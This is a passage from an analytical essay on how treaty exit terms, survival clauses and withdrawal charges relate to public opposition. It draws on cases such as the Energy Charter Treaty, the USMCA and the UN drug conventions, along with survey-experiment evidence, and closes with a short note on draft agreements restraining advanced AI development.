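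The departing EU states have tried to remove the survival clause among themselves. In its 2021 Komstroy ruling, the EU's highest court held that investors from one EU country could not use the treaty's arbitration against another. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Energy Charter Treaty member states sign declaration and initial inter se agreement* records that the EU and 26 of its 27 members declared in June 2024 that they agreed with the court. They then turned the declaration into a binding agreement. The agreement, annexed to the European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2025/1904* (2025), states that Article 26 "cannot and never could" serve as a basis for such cases, and that the survival clause therefore has no effect on them.

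The governments signed the agreement on 18 February 2026. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026), it took effect on 25 June, after Sweden and Germany had ratified it, and France and Bulgaria had also ratified it by September. Hungary did not sign. Agence Europe's *Energy Charter* reports that the European Commission had already decided in July 2025 to take Hungary to the EU's court for undermining the common position.

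The wording matters because it presents the agreement as a reading of what the treaty always meant, not as a change in the rules, which would more clearly take away rights that investors already had. Arbitrators have often read the treaty as covering disputes within the EU, and so have some courts outside it. According to Aceris Law, a Singapore court read Article 26 this way in January 2026 when it upheld an award of £183 million against Poland. The agreement may therefore protect its members poorly abroad.

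The agreement also doesn't affect the rights of investors from any other country. Swiss, Japanese and British companies can still sue, and Rockhopper's parent company is British. IISD's *Why Coordinated Withdrawal From the Energy Charter Treaty Remains Essential for Effective Climate Action* recommends further agreements to cancel the clause between departing states, including some outside the EU. If most future claims would again have come from inside the EU, the present agreement removes most of the burden, provided that arbitrators accept it.

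Cancelling the clause by mutual consent is a reasonable way to give later voters back their choice, because each state gives up its own investors' claims in return for relief from claims by the other states' investors. Investors who relied on the old rule lose out. The agreement spares those whose awards a state has already paid voluntarily and those whom a court has finally enabled to collect. The rest can pursue their claims only in the ordinary courts of the country they are suing.

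### The trade agreements with Canada and the United States

Investor arbitration drew much wider public attention when the EU proposed including it in trade agreements with Canada (CETA) and the United States (TTIP). Talks on TTIP began in 2013, and negotiations on CETA finished in 2014. Either side can end CETA on 180 days' notice, but its investment chapter, once in force, would protect investments made before termination for another twenty years.

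In 2014 the European Commission asked the public about investor arbitration in TTIP and received nearly 150,000 replies, most of them prepared by campaign groups. More than three million people signed a petition against TTIP and CETA, and at least 150,000 marched against them in Berlin in October 2015. The marchers had many complaints besides arbitration, including fears of weaker food standards. Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance had also damaged trust in the United States, especially in Germany. Opposition was much weaker in several other EU countries where the same terms would have applied.

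Secrecy strengthened the opposition. Negotiators worked on TTIP under a mandate that EU governments published only in October 2014, and members of the German parliament could read the joint drafts only in a supervised room. But openness did not end the protests, as the full text of CETA had been public for a year when the crowds marched in Berlin.

In 2015 the Commission also proposed replacing arbitrators chosen by the parties with a standing court, whose judges would be appointed in advance and whose rulings the loser could appeal. Canada accepted the court in February 2016, and the new text also affirmed each government's right to regulate. These changes answered the complaint that private lawyers were judging public policy, but foreign companies kept a right to sue that domestic companies lacked.

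In October 2016 Wallonia, a Belgian region of 3.6 million people, refused to let Belgium sign CETA, which held up an agreement covering more than 500 million. Its parliament objected to the investment court and worried about the region's farmers. Local politics also contributed, as the American company Caterpillar had just announced that it would close a factory there with some 2,000 jobs, and the region's governing Socialists were losing voters to a party further left. Wallonia gave way after Belgium promised to ask the EU's court whether the investment chapter was lawful. In 2019 the court approved the chapter, finding that the new tribunals could not call into question the level of protection the EU had chosen democratically.

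Most of CETA has applied since September 2017, but the investment court cannot start work until every member state has ratified the agreement. The French Senate voted against ratification in March 2024. The TTIP talks stopped after Donald Trump's election in 2016, so protest alone did not end them. In 2019, EU governments formally declared the negotiating mandate obsolete.

As with the Irish backstop, people opposed the agreements before ratification, so nobody who marched had yet lived under either one. The marchers objected mainly to the rules they expected and the companies that would use them. They said less about the length of the commitment, even though a twenty-year survival clause is about as strong a restraint on later governments as trade agreements contain. An experiment that varied what people learned about TTIP gives better evidence of which features changed people's minds.

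### North America's sixteen-year term

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994 had no end date, though any member could leave on six months' notice. Candidates in American elections attacked it for the next two decades, and by 2016 both main candidates for president wanted to renegotiate it. Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) concludes that approval by Congress had not been enough to secure NAFTA's legitimacy. Much of the anger came from factory towns that had lost work to Mexico, though competition from China hurt many of the same places, and voters did not always distinguish between the two causes.

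During the renegotiation that produced the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), the United States proposed that the new agreement expire after five years unless all three countries renewed it. Canada and Mexico refused, because companies would hesitate to build a factory that might lose its market so soon. The International Trade Administration's *Final Provisions* (2023) sets out the compromise. The USMCA, which took effect on 1 July 2020, ends after sixteen years unless all three countries agree to a new term. They meet after six years to decide. If any of them declines, they meet every year until the agreement expires, and they can extend it at any time by exchanging letters from their heads of government.

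The new agreement also gives investors less protection against later governments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Mexico-Canada (USMCA) Trade Agreement*, investors can still bring claims involving Mexico over certain government contracts in oil, gas, power and other sectors, but in other cases they must try the national courts first. Canada and the United States ended investor arbitration between them after a three-year transition. The short transition mattered when Joe Biden cancelled the Keystone XL oil pipeline in January 2021. Its Canadian owner claimed some $15 billion, but in 2024 the arbitrators dismissed the case because NAFTA had already ended when Biden acted. Under a clause like the Energy Charter Treaty's, the arbitrators could probably have heard the full claim.

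At the USMCA's first review, on 1 July 2026, Canada and Mexico confirmed that they wanted another sixteen years. The United States declined to renew the agreement "in its current form", according to the American trade representative's statement, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026). The agreement remains fully in force and will expire on 1 July 2036 if nothing changes, according to the law firm White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026). Americans will elect a president in 2028 and again in 2032, and either winner could reverse the refusal with a letter if Canada and Mexico still agreed.

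A refusal with a ten-year delay is a mild form of exit, but the review then became entangled with disputes over American tariffs, migration and fentanyl. Canada walked away from talks in August and in September put tariffs on C$27.6 billion of American goods. By early December, Percival (2026) reported in *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks* that Canadian officials hoped for a preliminary deal at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, before 1 January, when Trump had threatened to double tariffs on cars to 50 per cent.

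The review clause is only partly to blame for this. The United States had imposed its tariffs on steel and cars under a national-security law while the agreement was in force, and it could already threaten to leave on six months' notice. But the clause gave it an occasion to ask for concessions on other matters, and such an occasion most benefits the country that can best bear the uncertainty. Brookings considers the review a procedural success that the three governments partly wasted. It sensibly recommends that future reviews keep to the agreement itself, but a government with an advantage has little reason to accept that limit.

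The design also gives voters little say. American law requires the trade representative to consult Congress and report to it before each review, but the president decides whether to extend. Renewal by heads of government makes a treaty easier to revise, but it doesn't make the revision much more democratic. Northern Ireland's consent vote, by contrast, gives the decision to an elected assembly.

### Cannabis and coca

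Three United Nations conventions govern illegal drugs, and almost every country belongs to them. The oldest, the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, limits cannabis, coca and opium to medical and scientific use. The 1988 convention requires states to make possession of drugs a crime, subject to their constitutional principles. A state can leave the 1961 convention with between six and eighteen months' notice, depending on the date, and has no further obligations under it afterwards. Changing the rules is much harder. Members of a UN commission can vote to move a substance from one list to another, but the text of the convention restricts cannabis, so a country that wants to allow shops to sell it needs an amendment that other governments will accept.

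Uruguay legalised cannabis in December 2013 without leaving the UN drug conventions. Its government argued that its duties to protect health and human rights came first, but legalisation still conflicts with the text of the 1961 convention. Canada's Liberals promised legalisation in the 2015 election and delivered it in October 2018. Their foreign minister, Chrystia Freeland, told a Senate committee that the law would put Canada in breach of some of its obligations and that the country had to be honest about this. To leave the 1961 convention before legalisation took effect, Canada would have had to give notice by the middle of 2017.

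Both countries could lawfully have withdrawn from the conventions but did not. The conventions also govern the trade in morphine and cooperation against traffickers, and a state that left would have risked a reputation as a haven for the drug trade. Breaching the conventions had milder consequences. The board that monitors them condemned both laws, but no state took either country to the International Court of Justice. American banking law caused Uruguay more trouble, because Uruguayan banks closed the accounts of pharmacies that sold cannabis for fear of losing their dealings with banks in the United States.

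Legalisation breached the treaty in both countries, but it had more public support in Canada. Most Canadians favoured it, while polls in Uruguay showed about 60 per cent of people against it. Uruguay's government legalised anyway. Its opponents came to accept the policy, and the opposition coalition that took office in 2020 left the legal market in place.

Bolivia had an older dispute over the same convention. It joined in 1976 under a military ruler, Hugo Banzer, which committed it to ending coca-leaf chewing within 25 years of the convention's entry into force. Indigenous people in the Andes have chewed the leaf for thousands of years. Evo Morales, who had led the coca growers' union, became president in 2006, and a new constitution in 2009 protected coca as part of the country's heritage. Bolivia first asked the other parties to delete the ban on chewing, but the proposal failed after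 the United States and more than a dozen other governments objected.

Bolivia then left the convention, with effect from January 2012, and applied to rejoin with a reservation allowing traditional uses of the leaf in its territory. The convention lets a state join with such a reservation unless a third of the parties object within a year. Blocking Bolivia would have taken objections from about sixty governments, but only fifteen objected, including Canada. Bolivia became a member again in February 2013. Canada legalised cannabis five years later without a reservation.

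Bolivia's approach restored a later majority's choice on one point and kept the rest of the treaty. It succeeded partly because Bolivia asked for little. A commercial cannabis market goes against the convention's central aim, so more governments might have objected if Canada had sought a reservation allowing one, leaving Canada outside the treaty. The approach is also unavailable where a treaty forbids reservations or lets any member veto new ones.

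These cases give only limited support to the claim that rigid rules lead to open defiance. Defiance is most likely when a treaty is hard to amend and breaking it has few consequences. The cannabis rule was rigid because states could not change it, although they could leave the treaty. Canada and Uruguay broke the rule because they wanted to keep the rest of the treaty and expected no serious penalty. When a breach would have more serious consequences, governments adjust their plans. Germany dropped its plan for licensed cannabis shops in 2023 after discussions with the European Commission, and in 2024 legalised only home growing and non-profit clubs.

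### What the opposition followed

| Agreement | Notice needed to leave | Duties after leaving | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Charter Treaty | One year | Twenty years for existing investments | Italy, Britain, the EU and others left |
| EU–Canada agreement | 180 days | Twenty years for existing investments, once the investment chapter is in force | Changed the investment rules before signing |
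| USMCA | Six months | None | The United States declined to renew but stayed in |
| Drug convention of 1961 | Six to eighteen months | None | Uruguay and Canada broke it, and Bolivia left and returned |

Opposition to treaties has not matched how hard they are to leave. A state could be free of the drug convention or NAFTA within eighteen months, yet both met opposition, and NAFTA was a grievance for twenty years. The Energy Charter Treaty had much the same survival clause from the start, but few people outside the energy business had heard of it until investors began to challenge climate policies. Hundreds of bilateral investment treaties have survival clauses of ten years or more, and hardly any have provoked a demonstration.

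The content of the rules better explains the opposition to these treaties. In every case, opponents disliked something specific the treaty required or protected, such as coal and oil investments, a foreign company's right to sue, or a ban on a traditional plant. Most had wanted a different policy before they took an interest in the treaty.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation for opposition to these agreements. It mattered in the campaign against TTIP, but the drug conventions have been public for decades, and publishing CETA did not calm its critics. Secrecy probably helps campaigners attract people who would otherwise ignore a trade agreement.

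Losses matter most when they fall on people who can organise. Coca growers had a union and later saw one of their own become president, and American factory workers lived in swing states. The Energy Charter Treaty is an exception, because its costs were spread thinly across taxpayers and its most active critics were climate groups with no financial stake. Losses are also hard to separate from a rule's content, which largely determines who loses.

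The terms of exit had a clearer influence on what governments did once they had decided to object. Bolivia lawfully left the drug treaty and rejoined it. The United States could withhold renewal of its trade agreement without leaving. The EU states, which faced twenty years of investment claims after leaving, wrote a second treaty stating that the first had never applied between them. Long survival clauses did not produce more opposition in these cases, but they prolonged a dispute that exit might have ended and that will probably last into the 2040s.

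## Statistics and survey experiments on withdrawal and voter backlash

Four agreements are too few to separate the effect of exit terms from the other differences between drug, trade and energy agreements. Researchers have counted exit clauses and withdrawals across hundreds of treaties, and have asked thousands of people to judge agreements whose terms varied at random. The counts cover real decisions but leave their causes uncertain. The experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect, though only for how people answer a questionnaire.

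### Exit clauses and actual exits

Koremenos (2016) drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations treaty series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. About 70 per cent have a withdrawal clause, but only 19 per cent have an escape clause, which lets a state temporarily suspend some duties without leaving.

A withdrawal clause may still leave a new government with little freedom. A treaty that allows exit on three months' notice and one that allows it only after fifteen years both count towards the 70 per cent. In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) examined the clauses in more detail, including how long a state must wait before giving notice and how long the notice period lasts. These two periods matter more to a successor government than whether the treaty has a clause at all.

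States use withdrawal clauses, but not often. *Exiting Treaties*, a 2005 law review article, counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the United Nations since 1945. Some were routine, as when a state leaves an old labour convention because it has joined the replacement. Exits from investment treaties are more recent and come mostly from a few countries. Between 1995 and 2021, governments unilaterally ended 176 bilateral investment treaties, and India, Ecuador and Indonesia accounted for 121 of them.

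*Hello, Goodbye* (2019), by the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, examines why states leave international organisations. It covers 493 organisations since 1945 and finds about 200 withdrawals, roughly three a year worldwide. The two used regression analysis to compare states that left with those that stayed, and found that nationalism at home did not explain the exits well. States were more likely to leave when their foreign policy preferences had moved away from those of other members, when other states had already left, and when a leading member had left. Most of the exits attracted little public attention, so these results make it hard to treat withdrawal in general as a revolt by voters.

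### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The United States has left more international organisations than any other country. *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) lists 14 US withdrawals announced between 1919 and 2018, 13 of them after 1945. Democratic administrations made seven of those 13 and Republican administrations six. Few voters would have noticed the exits from the International Tin Council or the International Rubber Study Group. The list covers only formal organisations with their own secretariats, so it omits Donald Trump's first exit from the Paris Agreement.

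Trump's second administration has left far more bodies. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris Agreement, and both exits took effect a year later. In July 2025 the administration announced it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, at the end of 2026. The January 2026 order that covered the UN climate convention named 66 bodies. Thirty-one belonged to the United Nations system, where "withdrawal" often meant only that American officials would stop attending and paying. Several others were too informal for the earlier list. Even so, the order probably named about as many formal organisations as the United States had left since 1945.

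These exits fit some of the earlier patterns. Politicians justified more than 90 per cent of American withdrawals and threats between 1919 and 2022 by appealing to national interests, usually the cost of membership or a danger to security or sovereignty, and Trump did the same in his order. Argentina may also have been imitating the United States when it announced its departure from the WHO about two weeks after the American order. But withdrawals are no longer roughly balanced between the parties. An administration that calls itself nationalist is now responsible for a large share of the withdrawals on record, so the finding that nationalism explains little may not hold once the data are updated.

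The United States probably did not leave because it resented being locked in. It could leave most of these bodies within about a year, and many had required little of it beyond money and attendance. Its departure from the WHO is relevant to exit charges, however. Congress's 1948 resolution approving membership reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided that the country met its financial obligations for the current year. The United States left with about $260 million in dues unpaid, and officials denied that the law required payment first. The sum was tiny for the American government, which suggests that it refused to pay on principle or to please supporters. A later government elsewhere could do the same with a larger bill.

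The United States has decided to leave UNESCO three times, in 1983, 2017 and 2025, and rejoined after the first two exits. Voters remained free to change course, but UNESCO lost a major contributor for nearly two decades after the first exit and could not rely on American funding after the second.

### Import competition and nationalist votes

Economists have better evidence on why people vote for parties that oppose international commitments. In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2018), Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied 76 elections in 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. They measured each region's exposure to Chinese imports by the industries it had specialised in before the imports surged. A region that made textiles or furniture was much more exposed than one that made aircraft.

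A local slump might both draw in imports and anger voters, so simply comparing regions could mislead. Colantone and Stanig therefore predicted Europe's imports from China using China's exports to the United States in the same industries. Those exports reflect China's growing capacity to produce, which is unrelated to a slump in any one European region. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to Chinese imports raised the vote for radical-right parties by about 1.7 percentage points, when these parties averaged around 5 per cent. Colantone and Stanig also found that a similar increase added about two points to the Leave vote in Britain's 2016 referendum.

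David Autor and colleagues estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016, and therefore the presidency, if Chinese import competition had grown half as fast. The estimate relies on the strong assumption that nothing else would have changed, but it shows how a modest effect can decide a close election.

This research gives much more support to the view that economic losses contribute to backlash than to the view that voters object to being bound. The competition came mainly from China's growth, which would have affected these towns under treaties of almost any length. Colantone and Stanig also found that people in exposed regions moved to the right even if their own jobs were safe, so the votes reflected worry about the community as well as personal loss. Retraining or regional aid might have reduced the backlash more than a shorter notice period.

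### What Brexit did to opinion elsewhere

Support for leaving the European Union fell in other member states after the British vote, although many politicians had expected the vote to encourage other countries to leave. In Finland, the share of people who told the European Social Survey that they would vote to leave fell from 28.6 per cent in 2016–17 to 15.4 per cent in 2020–22. The share also fell in every other member state with survey figures for both periods.

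Britain's difficulties probably made people elsewhere in the EU less inclined to leave, although the pandemic also changed how people saw the EU. Stefanie Walter, a political scientist in Zurich, found in surveys across the other 27 member states that people who thought Brexit was going well were more inclined to want their own country to leave than people who thought it was going badly. Views of the EU may also partly shape views of Brexit, since someone who already dislikes the EU is likely to judge Britain's departure kindly.

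If the British example did discourage others, seeing the difficulties of leaving reduced opposition to membership, whereas critics of making exit difficult predict more opposition. But those difficulties were mostly lost trade and years of negotiation, which voters might accept as a natural consequence of leaving. They could react differently to a penalty that negotiators wrote into a treaty to keep their country in.

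### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing withdrawals from treaties that are easy to leave with those from treaties that are hard to leave does not cleanly test the critics' prediction, because states choose exit terms partly according to how likely they think exit is. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* analyses exit costs as something states bargain over, and notes that agreements among many states are more likely to have low exit costs than agreements between two.

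The bias can make either strict or lenient terms seem to cause withdrawal. The EU asked for an exit charge in the food agreement because it feared that the next British government would leave. If that government does leave, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the strict terms caused the withdrawal. But a government that doubts it will stay in a treaty may insist on easy exit, and if it later withdraws, the lenient terms will seem to be the cause.

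Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 contentious treaties and 100 uncontroversial ones. Under easy terms, states leave 40 per cent of the contentious treaties and 5 per cent of the others. Strict terms halve both rates. The apparent effect of strict terms on withdrawal then depends on which treaties got them.

| Which treaties have strict terms | Exits under strict terms | Exits under easy terms | What strict terms seem to do |
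|---|---|---|---|
| The contentious ones | 20 per cent | 5 per cent | Quadruple exits |
| The uncontroversial ones | 2.5 per cent | 40 per cent | Prevent nearly all exits |
| Half of each, chosen by lottery | 11.25 per cent | 22.5 per cent | Halve exits |

Reliably measuring how a treaty's terms affect withdrawal would require assigning those terms by lottery, which no government does. Research on how governments approve agreements has the same problem. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) found that agreements the United States concludes as treaties, with the Senate's consent, last longer than executive agreements, which presidents can make without it. The Senate's approval may make an agreement harder to abandon, or presidents may go to the trouble of seeking it only for agreements they expect to last.

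Investment treaties partly avoid the problem, because many have a first term of ten or fifteen years and renew automatically unless a state gives notice in time. The date when a country can leave therefore depends on when the treaty was signed, and it is largely chance whether a new government takes office just before or just after that date. Comparing these two groups of governments would show fairly well whether being unable to leave a treaty makes a government more hostile to it. The comparison would not show how voters react, since hardly any of them know when an investment treaty comes up for renewal.

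Withdrawal counts also miss three kinds of opposition. Some treaties never enter the data because opponents stopped them before ratification, as British MPs did with the Irish backstop. Some governments stay in a treaty and break it, as Canada did with cannabis. Others stay in a treaty and do as little as they can to carry it out. If very strict terms mainly discourage governments from signing, the strict treaties that exist will have unusually strong support, and researchers will underestimate how much opposition strictness causes.

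### American opinion on leaving

Survey experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers randomly assign what each respondent reads. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas ran four of them in the United States. Before one experiment, held just ahead of the 2020 election, they told respondents that international organisations sometimes fall short and asked whether the country should stay in such bodies. About 65 per cent said it should definitely or probably stay, and 9 per cent said it should definitely leave.

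Two of the experiments used a conjoint design, in which people choose repeatedly between two options whose features vary at random. This lets researchers calculate how much each feature changes an option's chance of being chosen. Here 1,824 people chose between pairs of imaginary presidential candidates. A candidate who favoured leaving imperfect organisations gained about 5 percentage points among Republicans, but lost between 6 and 10 among Democrats and 4 or 5 among independents. Overall, the policy brought no gain.

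The other two experiments varied the reasons for leaving. In 2018, among 479 respondents who passed an attention check, 12 per cent of those given no particular reason supported withdrawal from an unnamed economic organisation, compared with 25 per cent of those who read that the organisation harmed American security, cost too much or worsened the effects of globalisation. The second experiment, with 1,854 people in 2020, described an imaginary candidate who boasted of having left NATO, the World Trade Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. Adding that these bodies did not serve American interests raised approval by about 6 points, mostly among independents.

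A third group in the 2020 experiment read instead that the organisations' headquarters needed to move, a reason meant to be too dull to persuade anyone. On average it had about half the effect of the appeal to national interests, and on two of the four questions it had no statistically significant effect. The difference between the two reasons was significant on only one question, so it is unclear how much the content of the reason matters. Some people may be swayed by almost any explanation for leaving, which gives politicians some room to create opposition to a treaty, whatever its exit terms.

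### Which terms people dislike

The best evidence on the trade protests of 2014 to 2016 comes from Germany. In July 2015, while the EU was negotiating with the United States, Hahm, Osnabrügge and colleagues surveyed a representative online panel for *Treaty Design and Trade Attitudes*. About 3,000 people each compared four pairs of possible agreements, which differed in tariffs, product rules, endorsements and the body that would settle disputes.

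The choice of court mattered most. People chose versions that sent disputes to ordinary domestic courts about 19 percentage points more often than versions that used private arbitrators. Panels of government representatives fell in between. An endorsement from Germany's consumer organisation raised support by up to 15 points compared with one from the European Commission. The preference for domestic courts hardly varied with education or attitudes toward the United States.

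The 19-point difference between versions shows that respondents cared who would interpret the promises. It does not mean that domestic courts would have turned 19 per cent of Germans into supporters of the agreement, because respondents had to choose one version of each pair. They may have wanted to protect their parliament's freedom to change the law, or they may have distrusted private lawyers after a year of campaigning against them. The experiment cannot separate these motives, since it did not vary how long investors would keep their rights.

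Climate agreements provide the closest evidence on penalties. In summer 2012, Bechtel and Scheve surveyed 2,000 people each in France, Germany and Britain and 2,500 in the United States for *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (2012). Cost had the largest effect. Raising an agreement's cost from 0.5 to 1 per cent of national income cut its chance of being chosen by about 10 percentage points, and raising it to 2 per cent cut it by about 25. Increasing the number of participating countries from 20 to 160 added 15 points.

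They also varied what a country would pay for missing its emissions target. The three levels were equivalent to about $11, $32 and $43 a month per household in the United States. Across the four countries, people slightly preferred an agreement with the smallest sanction to one with none. The middle level reduced support by 2 points and the highest by 5. The small sanction appealed to the French and the Germans but not to the British or the Americans, and only to people who already wanted international action on climate change. The published article, *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*, also reports more support for agreements with a small sanction.

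A sanction for missing a target differs from a charge for leaving, but both raise the question of how much a government should pay for going back on a commitment. The results suggest that voters would tolerate a moderate exit charge but dislike a large one. Even the largest sanction reduced support much less than a modest rise in the cost of the policy itself did.

Legal force can also make an agreement more popular. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States for *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*. In both countries people preferred legally stronger climate agreements to weaker ones, and legal strength mattered more to the Chinese respondents. Some respondents also read that other countries were burning more coal. This barely reduced support for the most popular agreements, and it increased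 some Americans' support for formal legal duties.

These results count against the idea that people object to binding terms as such, but respondents probably imagined the terms binding other countries. Somebody who wants China held to its promises may be less pleased when the same clause stops a newly elected government in their own country from changing the policy.

### Breaking a promise and keeping one

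A treaty restrains a successor partly because voters may punish a government that breaks it. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies*, tested this on about 3,500 Americans recruited online. They read about an imaginary maker of metal brackets that was losing business to European imports, which the president then restricted. Of those who read no argument against the decision, 68.8 per cent approved, compared with 58.0 per cent of those who read that it broke a trade agreement and that Europe would sue.

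The 10.8-point drop in approval came mostly from people without a view on trade, among whom approval fell by 14 points. It fell by about 5 points among supporters of free trade and 6 among protectionists, and neither drop was statistically significant. Even when the restrictions broke an agreement, 88.9 per cent of protectionists approved of them. The groups were fairly small, so the difference between them may be partly chance, but the result makes sense because supporters of free trade already disliked the policy and protectionists wanted it regardless of the agreement.

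In a follow-up with about 500 people, Chaudoin compared three reasons for respecting the agreement: keeping one's word, avoiding retaliation and obeying international law. Each reduced approval of the restrictions by 10 to 12 points, although the effect of keeping one's word narrowly missed statistical significance. A government elected by people who strongly oppose a treaty would therefore lose few supporters by breaking it. Undecided voters are more likely to mind, especially if the other side can retaliate.

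Promises had a much larger effect in *International commitments and domestic opinion* (Tingley and Tomz, 2020). In late 2018 the researchers asked 2,230 Americans to imagine that the United States had either joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25 per cent, or refused to do either. Respondents then compared possible climate laws. When the alternative was no action, the pledge raised the share who preferred a 25 per cent cut, at $32 a month per household, from 64 to 78 per cent. When the alternative was a cheaper 10 per cent cut, the pledge raised that share from 36 to 65 per cent.

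The pledge also raised Republicans' support for the 25 per cent cut over no action by 19 points, from a minority to a majority. Telling people that the Paris Agreement carries no penalties made no difference. The effect held when Tingley and Tomz raised the price in a second experiment with 1,574 people. At $64 a month, the pledge increased support for the larger cut over the smaller one from 27 to 63 per cent.

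A third experiment, with 1,248 people, varied the pledge. When the government had promised only a 10 per cent cut, support for going further fell to 28 per cent, lower than with no pledge. An inherited commitment can therefore limit ambition as well as protect it. A weak target may seem like enough, even though the treaty allows a later government to exceed it.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of a pledge, because participants saw a reminder, as they chose, of which laws would honour the promise and which would break it. In a real debate, opponents would say that the promise was foolish or that the other party had no right to make it. The hypothetical pledge was attributed only to "the U.S. government", so participants did not know whether their own party or its rival had signed it. People often argue about this when a successor government wants to leave.

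### How voters abroad want to respond

How much a country loses by leaving depends partly on how other countries react. In *Public opinion on foreign policy responses to non-cooperation*, Walter (2026) brought together seven experiments on real disputes. About 3,000 people each in Finland and Sweden and 3,255 in Hungary considered sanctions on Russia, and many of the Finns and Swedes also considered Turkey's threat to veto their countries' entry into NATO. In two 2019 surveys, 10,792 and 11,543 people across the EU said how many exceptions from EU market rules Switzerland and Britain should get.

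Walter divided the respondents into four groups. One read only basic information, one read about the harm that refusing to compromise would cause, one read about the risk that a compromise would encourage imitation, and one read about both. In the British case, the harm was worse trade, and the risk was that EU members would demand their own exceptions. Most respondents opposed generous concessions from the start, except in Hungary. Reading about the harm made respondents more willing to compromise than reading about the risk did.

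Across the seven cases combined, the effects were statistically significant only among respondents who saw the other country's behaviour as uncooperative and the consequences as harmful. On average, about three-quarters of respondents held this view. Reading about the risk of imitation changed opinions little compared with reading the basic information, probably because respondents had already thought of that risk. When they read about both the cost and the risk, the effect of the cost disappeared.

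Between 22 and 25 per cent of respondents in the two EU surveys said they would probably or definitely vote for their own country to leave. Many Eurosceptics wanted a good deal for Britain because it would set a precedent. Most other people had reason to be firm, to avoid such a precedent. A government that insists on an exit charge may therefore be responding to its own voters as much as to its estimated losses. This could push the charge above real costs, which would give voters in the departing country a better reason to complain.

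### From survey answers to real politics

Conjoint experiments have predicted real votes well in at least one setting. *International climate adaptation assistance*, a Swiss study, cites validation work in which the method closely reproduced the results of votes in Swiss towns on individual citizenship applications. Residents had received leaflets describing each applicant before they voted. A survey can imitate a leaflet fairly easily, but it is much harder to imitate a treaty becoming a grievance over 20 years, with newspapers and party leaders on both sides.

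Most of the experiments also ask for an opinion at a single moment, and respondents give up nothing by answering, but backlash requires organisation. A treaty that 60 per cent of people mildly dislike may survive for decades, while one that 10 per cent detest may bring down a government if those people live in the right constituencies. To study backlash, researchers would have to measure whether people give money, change their vote or join a campaign.

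The moral question also stays open, because surveys can show that people consider a commitment fair but not that it is fair.

### Where the two kinds of evidence meet

Both the withdrawal counts and the survey experiments indicate that there was no general revolt against international commitments, at least before 2025. Withdrawals were rare, and most Americans wanted to stay in international organisations even after reading about their flaws. Both also suggest that opposition depends more on what an agreement does and who is arguing about it than on being bound. Import competition changed votes even under treaties that states could leave in six months. In the climate surveys, the price of the policy mattered far more than the size of the sanction.

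The worldwide data and the 2018 experiment seem to conflict over nationalism. The worldwide data show little connection between nationalism and withdrawal, but in the experiment 42 per cent of Republicans favoured withdrawal, compared with 4 per cent of Democrats. Timing explains part of the difference. American parties have divided more sharply over international cooperation since the mid-1990s, while many of the earlier exits concerned technical bodies that neither side cared about. Votes for nationalist parties also lead to withdrawal only if those parties win power and then choose to leave, which seldom happened in the period the data cover.

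Tingley and Tomz found that a Paris pledge increased support for climate action even among Republicans, but American voters have twice elected a president who then left the agreement. Both can be true because people choose a president for many reasons, and a voter who mildly prefers to honour the pledge may care more about prices or immigration. Public support for keeping a promise therefore gives a foreign partner only limited protection. This strengthens the partner's case for making withdrawal harder, but it doesn't show how much harder it should be.

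### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied how long an agreement lasts, the penalty for leaving it or whether it binds a later government. The sanctions in Bechtel and Scheve's survey resemble a penalty for leaving, and Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer varied legal strength. Halali and Perez let participants bind those who came after them, but in a game about a shared pool, without rival parties.

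A better test would describe the same policy to everyone and vary how firmly the treaty binds. Some people would read that a state can leave on six months' notice, and others that it must wait ten years. The charge for leaving would be zero, the partner's actual costs, or three times those costs. The survey would also vary whether the respondent's own party or its main rival had signed the treaty, and whether the treaty covered something ordinary, such as food standards, or a weapon that could kill millions.

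Respondents would then learn that an election had brought in a government that disliked the treaty. They could choose to keep the treaty, leave lawfully and pay, or break it. If binding terms cause backlash by themselves, a long lock-in should make even people who like the policy more willing to break the treaty. If the backlash is due to the policy, the lock-in should mainly affect people who already opposed it. A final question could let respondents donate part of their survey payment to a campaign for or against the treaty, which would measure more than a passing opinion.

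Such a study would have to be large. If about half of people support breaking the treaty, it would need about 3,100 people, split into two equal groups, to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference between them. Testing whether the effect is five points larger among the policy's opponents than among its supporters would require about 12,500.

Researchers could do part of this with a real treaty, the British food agreement. They could interview the same voters now and after the next general election, and tell a random half about the exit charge each time. If Reform UK or the Conservatives win, the second round would record what people think of a charge that their new government might have to pay.

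## Draft agreements on advanced AI

No government has signed a treaty to halt the development of advanced AI, but researchers have drafted terms for one. The drafts involve two kinds of promise that later voters would have to accept. A state might promise to fund a joint AI project and stay in it, or not to build dangerous AI, and it could make either promise without the other.

### Joining a project and holding back

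The argument from catastrophic harm supports the promise to hold back more directly than the promise to fund a joint laboratory. If one country builds a system that nobody can control, other countries' restraint will not protect them. When a country stops paying for the laboratory, the other members can make up the difference or do less research. Neither outcome is catastrophic, so the usual case for letting later voters change their minds applies to the funding promise.

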